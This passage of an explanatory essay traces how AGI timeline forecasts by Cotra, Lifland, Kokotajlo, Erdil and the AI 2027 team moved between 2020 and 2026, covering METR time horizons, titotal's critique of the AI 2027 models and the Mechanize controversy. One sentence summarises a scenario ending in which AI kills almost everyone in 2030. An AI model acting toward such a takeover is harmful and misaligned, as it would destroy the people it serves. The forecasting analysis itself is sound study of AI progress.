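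Some evidence suggested later dates. Under Chinchilla's rule, the data needed to train a network grows in proportion to its size, rather than to its size raised to the power of 0.8. A brain-sized network has 100,000 times as many parameters as the game-learning model in Cotra's report, so it would need 100,000 times as much data instead of 10,000 times. That tenfold increase nearly cancels her correction for cheaper computing.

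Chinchilla thus gave some Metaculus forecasters a reason to expect AGI sooner and Cotra a reason to expect it later. A better training method reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. But Cotra had set the size of the AI model by comparison with the brain, and the paper implied that a model of that size would need more training data. A reader objected that discovering a better method couldn't delay AGI. This seems right, since developers could keep using the old one.

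Another reader disputed Cotra's most important reason, arguing that research is often limited by computing power rather than by people. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to run, even infinitely fast researchers would only double its speed, far short of her factor of ten.

She had also been surprised that companies weren't selling language models more vigorously. She had expected, for example, assistants that write emails or do simple shopping. ChatGPT came out less than four months later.

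### Lifland moves four times

Lifland kept revising his date for longer than the others. The AI Futures Project records his medians and what he remembers of his reasons.

| When | Median | What moved him |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Starting point, close to Karnofsky's estimate at the time |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Faster progress than he expected on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4, and more thought about Cotra's update |
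| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly the company of people with earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from his own forecasting model, and scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills |

The dates for 2021 and 2022 are for transformative AI and the later ones are for AGI, so the 28-year change is approximate. Lifland says he has forgotten exactly why he changed his forecast in January and mid-2024.

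MATH is a set of difficult problems from high school competitions. In 2021, the best language models solved about 7% of them, and in June 2022 Google's Minerva solved about half. MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects with multiple-choice questions. The record scores on both tests came from fairly simple, mostly familiar methods and a lot of computation, as the scaling hypothesis would predict.

In 2021, Lifland discounted the early dates he heard, reasoning that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to go into AI safety. This was sensible, but it also gave him a reason to dismiss people who had better evidence.

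### Should they have moved sooner?

Yudkowsky complained that other people spend years updating in directions he could have predicted. A forecaster who expects to be more worried next year should be more worried today. If someone gives AGI by 2036 a 10% chance but thinks there is a 50% chance they will say 30% a year from now, then 10% is too low. Even if their forecast otherwise fell to zero, the average would be 15%.

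This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, and it allows for surprises. Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote about this pattern in 2023, accepted that it can make sense to become more worried after GPT-4 if you hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon. Cotra's move from 15% to 35% is not suspicious by itself, because a well-calibrated forecaster who starts at 15% has up to a 43% chance of reaching 35% at some point (15 divided by 35). If forecasters who started at 15% reached 35% more often than that, their original 15% would have been too low.

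It also isn't suspicious that many people changed their forecasts at the same time, because one unexpected result can surprise all of them. But when ten forecasters react to the same result, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had learned something different.

Well-calibrated forecasts can move steadily in one direction for years. If an event has a 10% chance of happening within a decade, then nine times out of ten it won't happen, and the forecast probability should fall a little each year until it reaches zero. But this effect is the opposite of the trend from 2020 to 2024, because years without AGI should normally push the median date later. The Metaculus median did move later in 2021, but 15 years is far too large a shift for 14 months in which nothing decisive happened.

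Lifland's record is harder to defend. In 2021, he started with a little more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. By December 2024, his median for AGI was 2032, which implies at least a 50% chance by 2036. If we ignore the change of milestone from transformative AI to AGI, a calibrated forecaster would make a move that large only about one time in five. He may have been unlucky, but he more likely underestimated the evidence at the start.

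A forecaster who underestimates the evidence would revise in the same direction several times before catching up. Cotra noted that she had an incentive to revise too little, because a big change would make her earlier view look less reasonable. Some of her reasons for revising also didn't depend on anything that had happened since 2020. For example, she could have lowered the bar for a transformative model in the original report.

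A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* suggests that people can make the opposite mistake and keep updating on evidence that isn't independent. For example, if Lifland changes his forecast because of GPT-4, then changes it again because GPT-4 has led his colleagues to expect AGI sooner, he counts some of the same evidence twice. This may have happened in mid-2024, since he partly attributes his change then to the people around him.

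Forecasters who have updated too slowly should move further in the same direction, but those who have counted evidence twice should move back toward their earlier forecast. In 2025, Lifland's median moved back to 2035, reversing three years of its earlier 28-year shift.

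## Why could forecasters with the same evidence differ by decades?

Many forecasts had moved earlier by late 2023, but forecasters still disagreed by decades. In November 2023, Habryka hosted a three-hour written debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. Their median estimates for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs were 4, 13 and 40 years away, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063. Each had spent hundreds of hours on the question, and they were looking at largely the same models and trends.

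### Four years or thirteen

Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from Cotra's 2020 framework, which Tom Davidson had extended to include AI speeding up research. Both expected the first transformative systems to be agents built from language models, but they disagreed about how much more computation and engineering these agents would take.

Kokotajlo still thought Cotra's computing requirement was a few orders of magnitude too high. He put less weight on the comparison with the brain, and he thought a developer could train a model mostly on short tasks and add a few long ones. For example, he suggested 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment and 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each (about twelve days). If a moment is one second, both parts contain the same amount of experience, so adding the long tasks only doubles the computation. Making every short example a million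 seconds long would multiply the computation by a million.

He also thought GPT-4 was fairly close to being able to speed up AI research. He guessed that OpenAI's researchers could improve their algorithms about ten times faster, without more chips, if they had AI engineers that thought at ten times human speed. He credited better algorithms with about half of past progress.

Cotra doubted that the first systems to do work recognisably like an engineer's would make research ten times faster. She expected companies to spend time fixing the systems' weaknesses and rearranging work around them. One weakness was that models were bad at learning anything really new from a few examples. GPT-3 could translate when given examples in its instructions, but it had already learned both languages in training, and the examples only identified the task as translation.

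She compared the AI she expected to a grizzly bear, which is born with instincts for catching salmon. Training would give the AI similar instincts for coding, but not the flexibility that lets humans, who evolved to hunt on the savannah, run companies. As in 2022, she thought AI could transform research without that flexibility, but she expected the many small gaps in its abilities to take more computation or work to overcome.

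Kokotajlo and Cotra also disagreed about whether AGI would arrive before easy increases in spending ran out. In 2023, companies could still train much larger models by buying more of the available chips. Within a few years, they would need new data centres and chip factories, and progress would slow. Kokotajlo thought AI would more likely than not reach the remote-work milestone before then. Cotra expected a training run to cost tens of billions of dollars in three or four years, and gave AI a 25% chance of reaching the milestone by that point.

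Cotra and Kokotajlo disagree less than it appears. Moving from 25% to 50% confidence that Kokotajlo is right takes evidence only three times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong, and two careful people can easily differ by that much. But because Cotra expected slower growth after the spending boom, that difference moved her median by nine years.

Cotra and Erdil both thought Kokotajlo hadn't taken enough account of Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo replied that people underestimate how long things take when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend, and that nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to allow for delays. He did allow for delays in his fastest scenarios. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, so he doubled the wait and got 2027.

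### Forty years

Erdil said that if he fully accepted the others' framework, he would probably agree with Cotra. But he gave only a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think a model like Davidson's had captured most of what mattered. If it hadn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

An example with invented numbers shows how this doubt can move a forecast from 13 years to 40. Suppose the chance of success within 40 years is 80% if the framework is right and 20% if it is wrong. Weighting the two cases equally gives 50%, so the median is 40 years. Most of the 27-year gap between Cotra and Erdil could therefore come from one judgement about how far to trust the framework.

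Erdil distrusted arguments with wild conclusions, partly because he had seen his own reasoning fail. He had once considered Cotra's evolution anchor a solid upper limit, then noticed he had missed a complication that turned out not to matter but could have. He was also struck by reports that GPT-4 played tic-tac-toe badly despite its other abilities. He expected the systems of the early 2030s to be valuable but to have similarly strange weaknesses, which would keep them from replacing people across the economy.

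Kokotajlo asked why fixing these weaknesses would take another 30 years after 2030, rather than 3 or 300. Erdil answered that he was giving the odds at which he would bet, based on intuition. He put a one-third chance on the wait being longer than 75 years. Because he relied on intuition, nobody can check how he got to 40 years the way they can check Cotra's inputs.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that debates about whether AGI will transform society are mainly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time. This describes Erdil's distrust of wild conclusions well, but it fits Kokotajlo and Cotra less well because they disagreed mostly about quantities, such as how much computation AGI requires.

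The debate produced one possible test, which was whether an AI trained on several kinds of video game could learn a completely different kind in about an hour of play. Erdil said that seeing an AI do this in 2025 would move him substantially towards Kokotajlo's view. Cotra would also have expected AGI sooner. Kokotajlo didn't think AI needed this ability to automate AI research, so the test mattered less to him.

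### What happened to the 2023 predictions

Kokotajlo also sketched a scenario in six stages, and everyone estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 if the world reached each one.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4 that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
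| Early 2025: a larger model that plays some games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: millions of people treat an agent like a coworker, and it keeps learning | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all the AI research at its developer | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Late 2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Erdil's estimate jumped from 30% to 95% because he took the early 2026 stage to mean that AI could run nearly the whole company. He said he might hardly change his estimate if AI could automate only research.

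In a 2026 comment on the LessWrong copy of Habryka's debate, Kokotajlo wrote that the world had roughly reached the late 2025 stage, a few months behind schedule. The main exception was that models still didn't learn continually. Erdil thought he must have imagined something more impressive in 2023, and that the stages had been too vague to settle such questions. He also thought progress had been faster than in about three quarters of the futures he had considered likely, but not fast enough to justify raising his estimate to 30%, so he didn't.

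Erdil thought the scenario looked good if every interval was made 70% longer, which would move the late 2025 stage to the end of 2026. Stretching the last stage by the same proportion would put superintelligent AGI in mid-2028, although Erdil himself did not apply the change to that stage. Kokotajlo pointed out that the scenario had always been a year or two faster than his actual forecast.

Two of Erdil's other predictions were clearly too slow. He had guessed that AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and it took less than two. He had also expected individual AI companies to earn about $30 billion a year in ten years. According to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, after two and a half years. Erdil later said he had been consistently too cautious because he was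 hedging in case scaling hit a bottleneck.

Cotra underestimated AI progress in some areas and overestimated it in others. After the debate, she funded tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. By early 2025, agents were improving on such tests about twice as fast as she had expected. But she had also expected that before agents could do hour-long coding tasks, there would be a product that could book flights and do simple shopping well enough for her to use. In early 2025, she still got almost no use out of AI agents.

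Kokotajlo's four years end in late 2027. His date for remote jobs looks too early, since MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI still fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. He also made a narrower prediction, that within four years AI would probably be able to build most of his machine learning experiments for him, even though he is a philosopher who doesn't code. Erdil thought it probably wouldn't be able to within fifteen. Programmers can now leave agents to do substantial projects alone, so Kokotajlo will probably be right about this.

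### Erdil's case for decades

By early 2025, Erdil had reduced his own median from 40 years to 30. In April of that year, his median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) explains why he still expected it later than most people in AI did.

He asked which trend people were extending when they predicted AGI within a few years. No benchmark measured the ability to do remote work, and the share of American income that goes to workers was changing so slowly that extending its trend would put AGI a century or more away. He thought revenue was the most reliable measure. By his estimate, the world pays about $20 trillion a year in wages for work that people can do remotely. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion a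 year in seven or eight years.

Since early 2023, however, Nvidia's annualised revenue had grown by a fairly constant $20 billion every quarter. At that rate, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. Erdil considered this too pessimistic and expected the growth rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings would then take about 26 years instead of seven, because each would take 1.43 times as long as the one before. His precedent was internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, at most twice more in the following quarter-century.

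So far, growth in AI revenue has sped up. Wiblin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at an annualised rate of 700% over about six months in 2026, starting from a much larger base than in 2023. At that pace, revenue would grow from $50 billion to $20 trillion in about three years. If it doubled once a year, that would take almost nine. The fastest of these extrapolations can't be taken literally, because if Anthropic's recent growth continued, its revenue would equal the world's entire current output in early 2028. Growth has to slow at some point, and Erdil's forecast depends on when it does.

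He also argued that AI would need enormous computing power to do everyone's remote work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but less than ten times faster at a task like online research, and he expected their advantage to be even smaller on harder work. He therefore guessed that AI would need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced. He estimated that all human brains together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, while Nvidia's data-centre chips provided about 4 × 10²¹ in total at the end of 2024.

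That is a gap of about 2,500 times. Erdil calculates that in 20 years, with annual spending of $10 trillion, there would be ten times as much computing power as in all human brains. But if computing power keeps tripling every year, as Wiblin says it has been, it will match all human brains in about seven years, or early 2032. The number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year, though, which Wiblin gives as a reason to doubt that the tripling will continue.

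Erdil's claim about revenue per chip has held up less well. In 2025, AI companies earned about $10,000 a year for each chip equivalent to Nvidia's H100, roughly the same as world output per person. He noted that this figure hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out, and he wouldn't have been surprised to see it fall by 2030. In 2026, the leading companies' revenue has grown much faster than the supply of computing power, and the cost of renting an H100 has risen by 50% since December 2025. This suggests customers are getting more value from each chip.

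### Can AI research speed up on its own?

Erdil could accept fast progress in coding and still expect a long wait for AGI because he doubted that AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone. He thought a researcher's job was nearly as hard to automate as other remote work. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and he believed many improvements to algorithms work only in large models. If the supply of chips stayed the same, a million automated researchers might therefore soon run out of useful things to do.

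He admitted that these arguments were "not very strong", and gave a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months in the next decade while the world's computing power at most doubled. He expected AI to cause explosive growth eventually, but only after it had automated much of the economy and paid for more factories, chips and data. Kokotajlo thought the process could start inside one company, well before most others had changed how they worked.

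Evidence from 2026 has strengthened Kokotajlo's case without settling the question. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes an update towards faster progress in software engineering. It raises the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, which is still less likely than not. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo moved his date for the narrower Automated Coder milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

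Progress has been fastest on tasks that a computer can check. A developer can have a model attempt such a task many times and automatically reward the successes. The Redwood writer expects that by the end of 2026, AI will complete half of some software tasks that would take people years or even decades, as long as the results are easy to check and the work doesn't need many new ideas. A freelance client's judgement is much harder to automate, which helps explain why AI still fails at most freelance projects despite its fast progress in software.

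Benchmarks can hide this difference. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the usual approach, building ever more complex benchmarks, a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. One such benchmark is OpenAI's GDPval, which tests models on realistic tasks that hundreds of experts helped to design. In Wiblin's account, AI can write large programs but still struggles to run a small business. Kokotajlo's dates are more plausible than Erdil's if AI research is mostly checkable work, but less plausible if it depends heavily on judgement about which experiments are worth running.

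### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would take decades to transform the economy. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Their definition of "normal" included technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

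They expected this to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Their example was a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. After experiences like this, hospitals have good reason to test new systems slowly, and they would still need to test a more capable model.

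Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI's economic effects would come late, but gave no date for AGI. If a company built a system in 2030 that met most definitions of AGI, they could still be right, as long as the economy took decades to change. Erdil predicted that both AGI and its economic effects would come late. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts his median for American economic growth above 5% a year at 2055 to 2060, more than a decade after his date for AI that can do remote work.

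In 2023, Kokotajlo had already answered the argument from slow adoption. He expected AI companies to use AI engineers long before other companies did. AI companies can change how they write code without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to adopt AI. If automated research inside a few companies is enough to produce superintelligence, slow adoption elsewhere won't give anyone much more time to prepare. His argument holds only if AI research can speed up without help from the wider economy, which Erdil doubts.

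Adoption has also been uneven. Within weeks of Anthropic releasing Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, tens of thousands of programmers began to praise its agents, and customers are now spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. But software is an easy case because programmers can test the result and undo mistakes. The 2026 revenue figures are evidence against the general claim that useful AI spreads slowly, but hospitals and courts may still adopt it more slowly than programmers did.

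### Missing abilities and rising costs

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, said in October 2025 that AI agents produced "slop" and would take about a decade to work properly. Among other problems, he said, they couldn't keep learning from experience. He had also seen at Tesla how long it takes to turn an impressive demonstration into a reliable product. His argument was about the technology itself, so it implies that AGI will arrive late.

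Two months later, Karpathy tried newer coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin presents this as a complete reversal. Karpathy did reverse his view of coding agents, but in the quotation he doesn't mention AGI or withdraw his ten-year estimate. The agents' improvement does weaken one of his reasons for that estimate, because they became much more useful without any obvious progress on continual learning.

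Reliability is still a problem. Wiblin cites a rule of thumb from METR that when models complete a set of tasks half the time on average, they always succeed at about a third of them, sometimes at another third, and never at the rest. Retrying helps with the middle third, but a company would still need staff for the tasks that models never complete.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, thinks AI may be missing ideas that nobody has had yet. He argues that people learn to do new things by forming new concepts, and then write down the results. A model trained on that writing can pick up thousands of skills without gaining the ability to form new concepts. He therefore doesn't accept that AGI must be close just because nobody can name an obstacle, since researchers often can't name what they are missing until they discover it.

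This is also an argument for late AGI, and it is hard to test because Benson-Tilsen can't say in advance which idea is missing. Original research by AI is probably the best evidence against it. In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, so AI can find at least some important results that mathematicians had not found. But a model can disprove a conjecture using concepts that people have already developed. The evidence would be stronger if AI systems regularly invented concepts that researchers then adopted.

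Toby Ord, who ran the 2017 forecasting exercise at Oxford, has focused on cost. Under the scaling formula that Gwern used for GPT-3, halving a model's prediction error takes about two million times as much computation. Letting models compute for longer on each question adds a cost that customers pay with every use. If progress depends on these increases in computation, it should slow when companies can no longer afford them.

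Better algorithms can offset some of this cost, as they did in the years after Cotra's 2020 report. Wiblin's main evidence from 2026 also includes the finding that letting models compute for longer during use contributed less to recent progress than people had believed. This weakens the argument that AI has improved mainly by becoming more expensive to run. But there is still a limit on how fast companies can increase spending on training, which Cotra had also used to explain why her median was later than Kokotajlo's.

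### Mechanize

In April 2025, Erdil published his case that AGI was decades away. That same month, he, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett launched Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to automate all work. All three had worked at Epoch AI, which Besiroglu co-founded. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI models can practise computer-based jobs and get scored on the results.

Many safety researchers were angry that some of the people who had produced Epoch AI's data were now using their expertise to bring automation closer. They had valued the data as a way to help the world prepare for advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy had paid for much of it. Critics worried that Epoch AI's research had been helping AI developers all along, and some questioned whether they could still trust the institute to be neutral.

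The founders' forecasts help explain their decision. If automation will take decades and spread gradually through the economy, speeding it up may look like a way to bring about a large increase in wealth sooner. Someone who expects AI to take over its own research by 2030 sees the same work as shortening the little time left to make AI safe.

Erdil's forecast was not an obvious sales pitch, since a company selling automation would normally benefit from saying that automation is close. According to FutureSearch, Besiroglu was one of the few forecasters who moved their dates later between 2023 and 2025. But long timelines also make it easier to justify speeding AI up, which gave Mechanize's founders a reason to find long timelines convincing.

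## How did AI 2027 reach its dates, and how have forecasts moved since?

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo's team published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI. A leading company automates its coding in early 2027, and within about a year its AI is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works.

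Eli Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. Kokotajlo thought AI models were already very good at most things except long tasks, which require noticing mistakes, breaking a problem into parts and trying another approach when stuck. Companies had trained them very little on such tasks, so he thought a few orders of magnitude more of this training might be enough. He also didn't know of any benchmark that would still challenge AI after 2027 if progress continued.

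By the time the scenario came out, Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028. Changing the year would have meant rewriting much of the story, and the whole team still thought 2027 was among the most likely years, so they kept it. They built their timelines models late in the project. Lifland said the models mainly explained the team's reasoning and had only a small effect on the scenario. So an error in the models doesn't refute the 2027 date, but the models also support it less than their length suggests.

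### What a time horizon measures

Both models use the time horizon, a measure that METR introduced in early 2025. METR gives AI systems a set of tasks, mainly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks (or estimates how long they would need). AI systems complete the vast majority of tasks that take people less than a minute, but do worse as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to a system's success rates to find the system's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds 50% or 80% of the time.

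*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it could do about 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% makes the horizon about five times shorter, so charts of the two can't be compared directly.

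Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. From 2024 it doubled about every three and a half months, though that rate is based on few data points. Forecasts differ greatly depending on which rate they use.

If the best systems had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026, and automating a job takes a horizon of one work-year (2,000 hours), the horizon has to become about 1,333 times longer, which takes 10.4 doublings. The dates below follow from different assumptions about those doublings.

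| First doubling takes | Every doubling takes as long | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | Spring 2032 | Early 2030 |

A forecaster who starts with a four-month doubling time and expects a date before autumn 2029 must therefore assume that doublings will speed up, or that AI can automate the job with a horizon shorter than a work-year. Most of the dispute over *AI 2027*'s models was about whether doublings would speed up.

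The people METR timed were skilled, but they weren't top experts and didn't know the particular tasks well. The same AI would have a shorter horizon if it were compared with experts doing familiar work. METR also uses only the times of people who succeeded. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland, pointed out that if only one person in 10,000 can do a task, and that person takes an hour, it still counts as an hour-long task.

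### Extending the trend

Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, using only 5% of its computing power. The forecasts assume that no catastrophe occurs and that neither governments nor AI companies slow development.

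AI 2027's simpler model extends METR's trend until it reaches the time horizon needed for a superhuman coder. The table gives the forecasters' central estimates, most of which have wide ranges.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon needed | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
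| Chance that doublings speed up | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that they stay constant | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that they slow down | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 4 months |

Lifland thought a six-month horizon would be enough if researchers measured it on real work and against the best engineers. He raised this to ten years because METR's tests differ from real work. His 80% range for the ten-year figure was one month to 1,200 years.

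Going from 15 minutes to ten work-years takes about 16.3 doublings. From March 2025, that would take until spring 2031 at a constant 4.5 months per doubling, or until spring 2028 if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Lifland's version of the model gave an earlier median, August 2027, mainly because it also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, even in the runs with "constant" doublings.

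### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the second model, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The best AI systems scored about 0.6 on the five tasks he and Jurkovic used. They estimated that the best person would average about 1.5 with eight hours for each task, and estimated from a fitted curve that AI would reach that score in 2026. The model then adds the time from that score to a superhuman coder, measured in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

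| What AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
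| Sum of the above | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch's professional forecasters expected most of these steps to take much longer. They were especially doubtful about work without automatic feedback, because AI agents had checked their scores on RE-Bench about ten times as often as human experts did. FutureSearch also argued in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that a team of agents has a lot to decide even on one well-defined project, including which approach to try first and how to combine their work. FutureSearch (2026) summarised its reasons for expecting later dates as research bottlenecks, the companies' commercial incentives and government intervention.

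In the model, AI speeds up its own development, so the forecast times are shorter than the sums in the table. The forecasters published these dates for a superhuman coder in April 2025, with 80% ranges.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
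| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Everyone in the table gave a later overall forecast than their models produced. Lifland thought the models might be wrong or leave something out, and he expected a superhuman coder in 2030 and AGI in 2031. These distributions peaked close to 2027, the year in the scenario's title, but nobody in the table gave that year as their overall median.

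### The case against the models

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal (2025) examined the code behind both. He mainly criticized the curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an infinite number of doublings takes only 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, however short it was at the start. The forecasters hadn't explained why they chose 10%, and their code treated the figure as certain.

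A Reddit user tested this by starting the model at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. At a constant 4.5 months each, the 36 extra doublings would take more than 13 years. But the median moved only to 2035, and the most likely date was still in mid-2026. Lifland replied that anyone who shortens the starting horizon should also reduce the chance that doublings speed up, because the reasons to expect a speed-up are stronger for long tasks. This is a fair point, but it means the model gives sensible answers only if the user adjusts it by judgement.

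In his AXRP interview, Lifland gave two reasons to expect a curve of roughly this kind. AI should eventually be better than people at tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite, and a constant doubling time can never produce that. He also thinks that AI needs fewer new skills to go from 100-year to 500-year tasks than from one-minute to five-minute tasks, since an AI that can manage a century-long project can already plan and correct its mistakes.

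The first reason doesn't tell us when the speed-up will begin. Lifland said the method's two biggest limitations were the difficulty of setting the curve's shape and wide disagreement about what horizon full coding automation needs. The second reason is plausible for people, but titotal doubted that it applied to language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from than of long ones. METR's data could test Lifland's theory, which predicts that AI's success rate should fall less steeply as tasks get longer. He said that this didn't seem to be happening yet.

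In 2025, METR had only 11 data points, too few to settle the question. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the data closely. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. METR's long-term trend, if it continued, would reach Jurkovic's requirement in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035, while a curve that levelled off at ten hours would never reach either. But titotal also noted that most such curves predict superhuman coders within ten years, because they assume current trends will continue. The critique therefore supports wide ranges more than it supports late dates.

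Other objections were about how little the models depended on data. The "benchmarks" model's code didn't use the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates, which differed from the curve's. The forecasters had also guessed the highest score AI could reach. When titotal let the data determine that ceiling, the curve levelled off near the existing scores. Lifland answered that this result made no sense because known solutions scored 1.0. He was right, but this also means the data couldn't determine the date without a guess about the ceiling.

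The team had publicly shared a graph that didn't come from either model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier rather than 10%. The graph also left out the two earliest AI systems, which made the curve appear to fit better. Kokotajlo had used a version of it to show that a new AI system was consistent with the scenario's prediction.

### The reply and the corrections

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph didn't represent the model well, dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth, and accepted that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and called their model the best available. They first wrote that the criticism wouldn't significantly change their overall median, but later edited this to say that it might.

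By then, Lifland had revised both models in response to suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The time-horizon model's median had moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the other model's from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, accounting better for diminishing returns to research, added 13 months to the first median and eight to the second.

The forecasters also found a bug in how the code calculated AI's contribution to research. If AI made progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once it was a superhuman coder, the multiplier halfway between should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the bug made the median date about nine months too early.

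titotal had noticed a symptom of the same fault. Running the model backwards implied that AI was speeding up progress by 66% compared with 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%. The formula in the code let the multiplier fall below 1 in the past, as if researchers had worked more slowly than they would have with no AI at all. The intended formula couldn't do this.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing all the problems that titotal and Johnson found moved the time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. The project defended its work largely by arguing that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This is reasonable as long as readers know which parts are intuition. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that their forecast "relies substantially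 on intuitive judgment". It would have been more useful in April 2025, when the scenario was reaching almost a million readers.

People also argued about the word "bad" in titotal's title. The AI Futures Project accepted that the original model had a few outright errors, but didn't think they made it bad. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, was grateful for the substance of the critique but said readers would have recognised strong disagreement without that word. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post, who had helped with many decisions about *AI 2027*, said the scenario involved nothing so crude. Another reader would have accepted a title calling the graphs made up and unjustified, since that is at least a specific criticism.

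Whether it was fair to call the model "bad" depends on its purpose. It was a poor way to derive a date from METR's measurements, because the answer depended heavily on numbers the forecasters had chosen. It was more useful for setting out their beliefs in enough detail for outsiders to find the mistakes. But titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on the forecast, and called for plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, a reply from outside the project, praises the technical analysis but finds titotal much too confident in these broader conclusions.

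### Later dates in 2025

This table gives the two forecasters' medians for AGI, in the project's TED-AI sense.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
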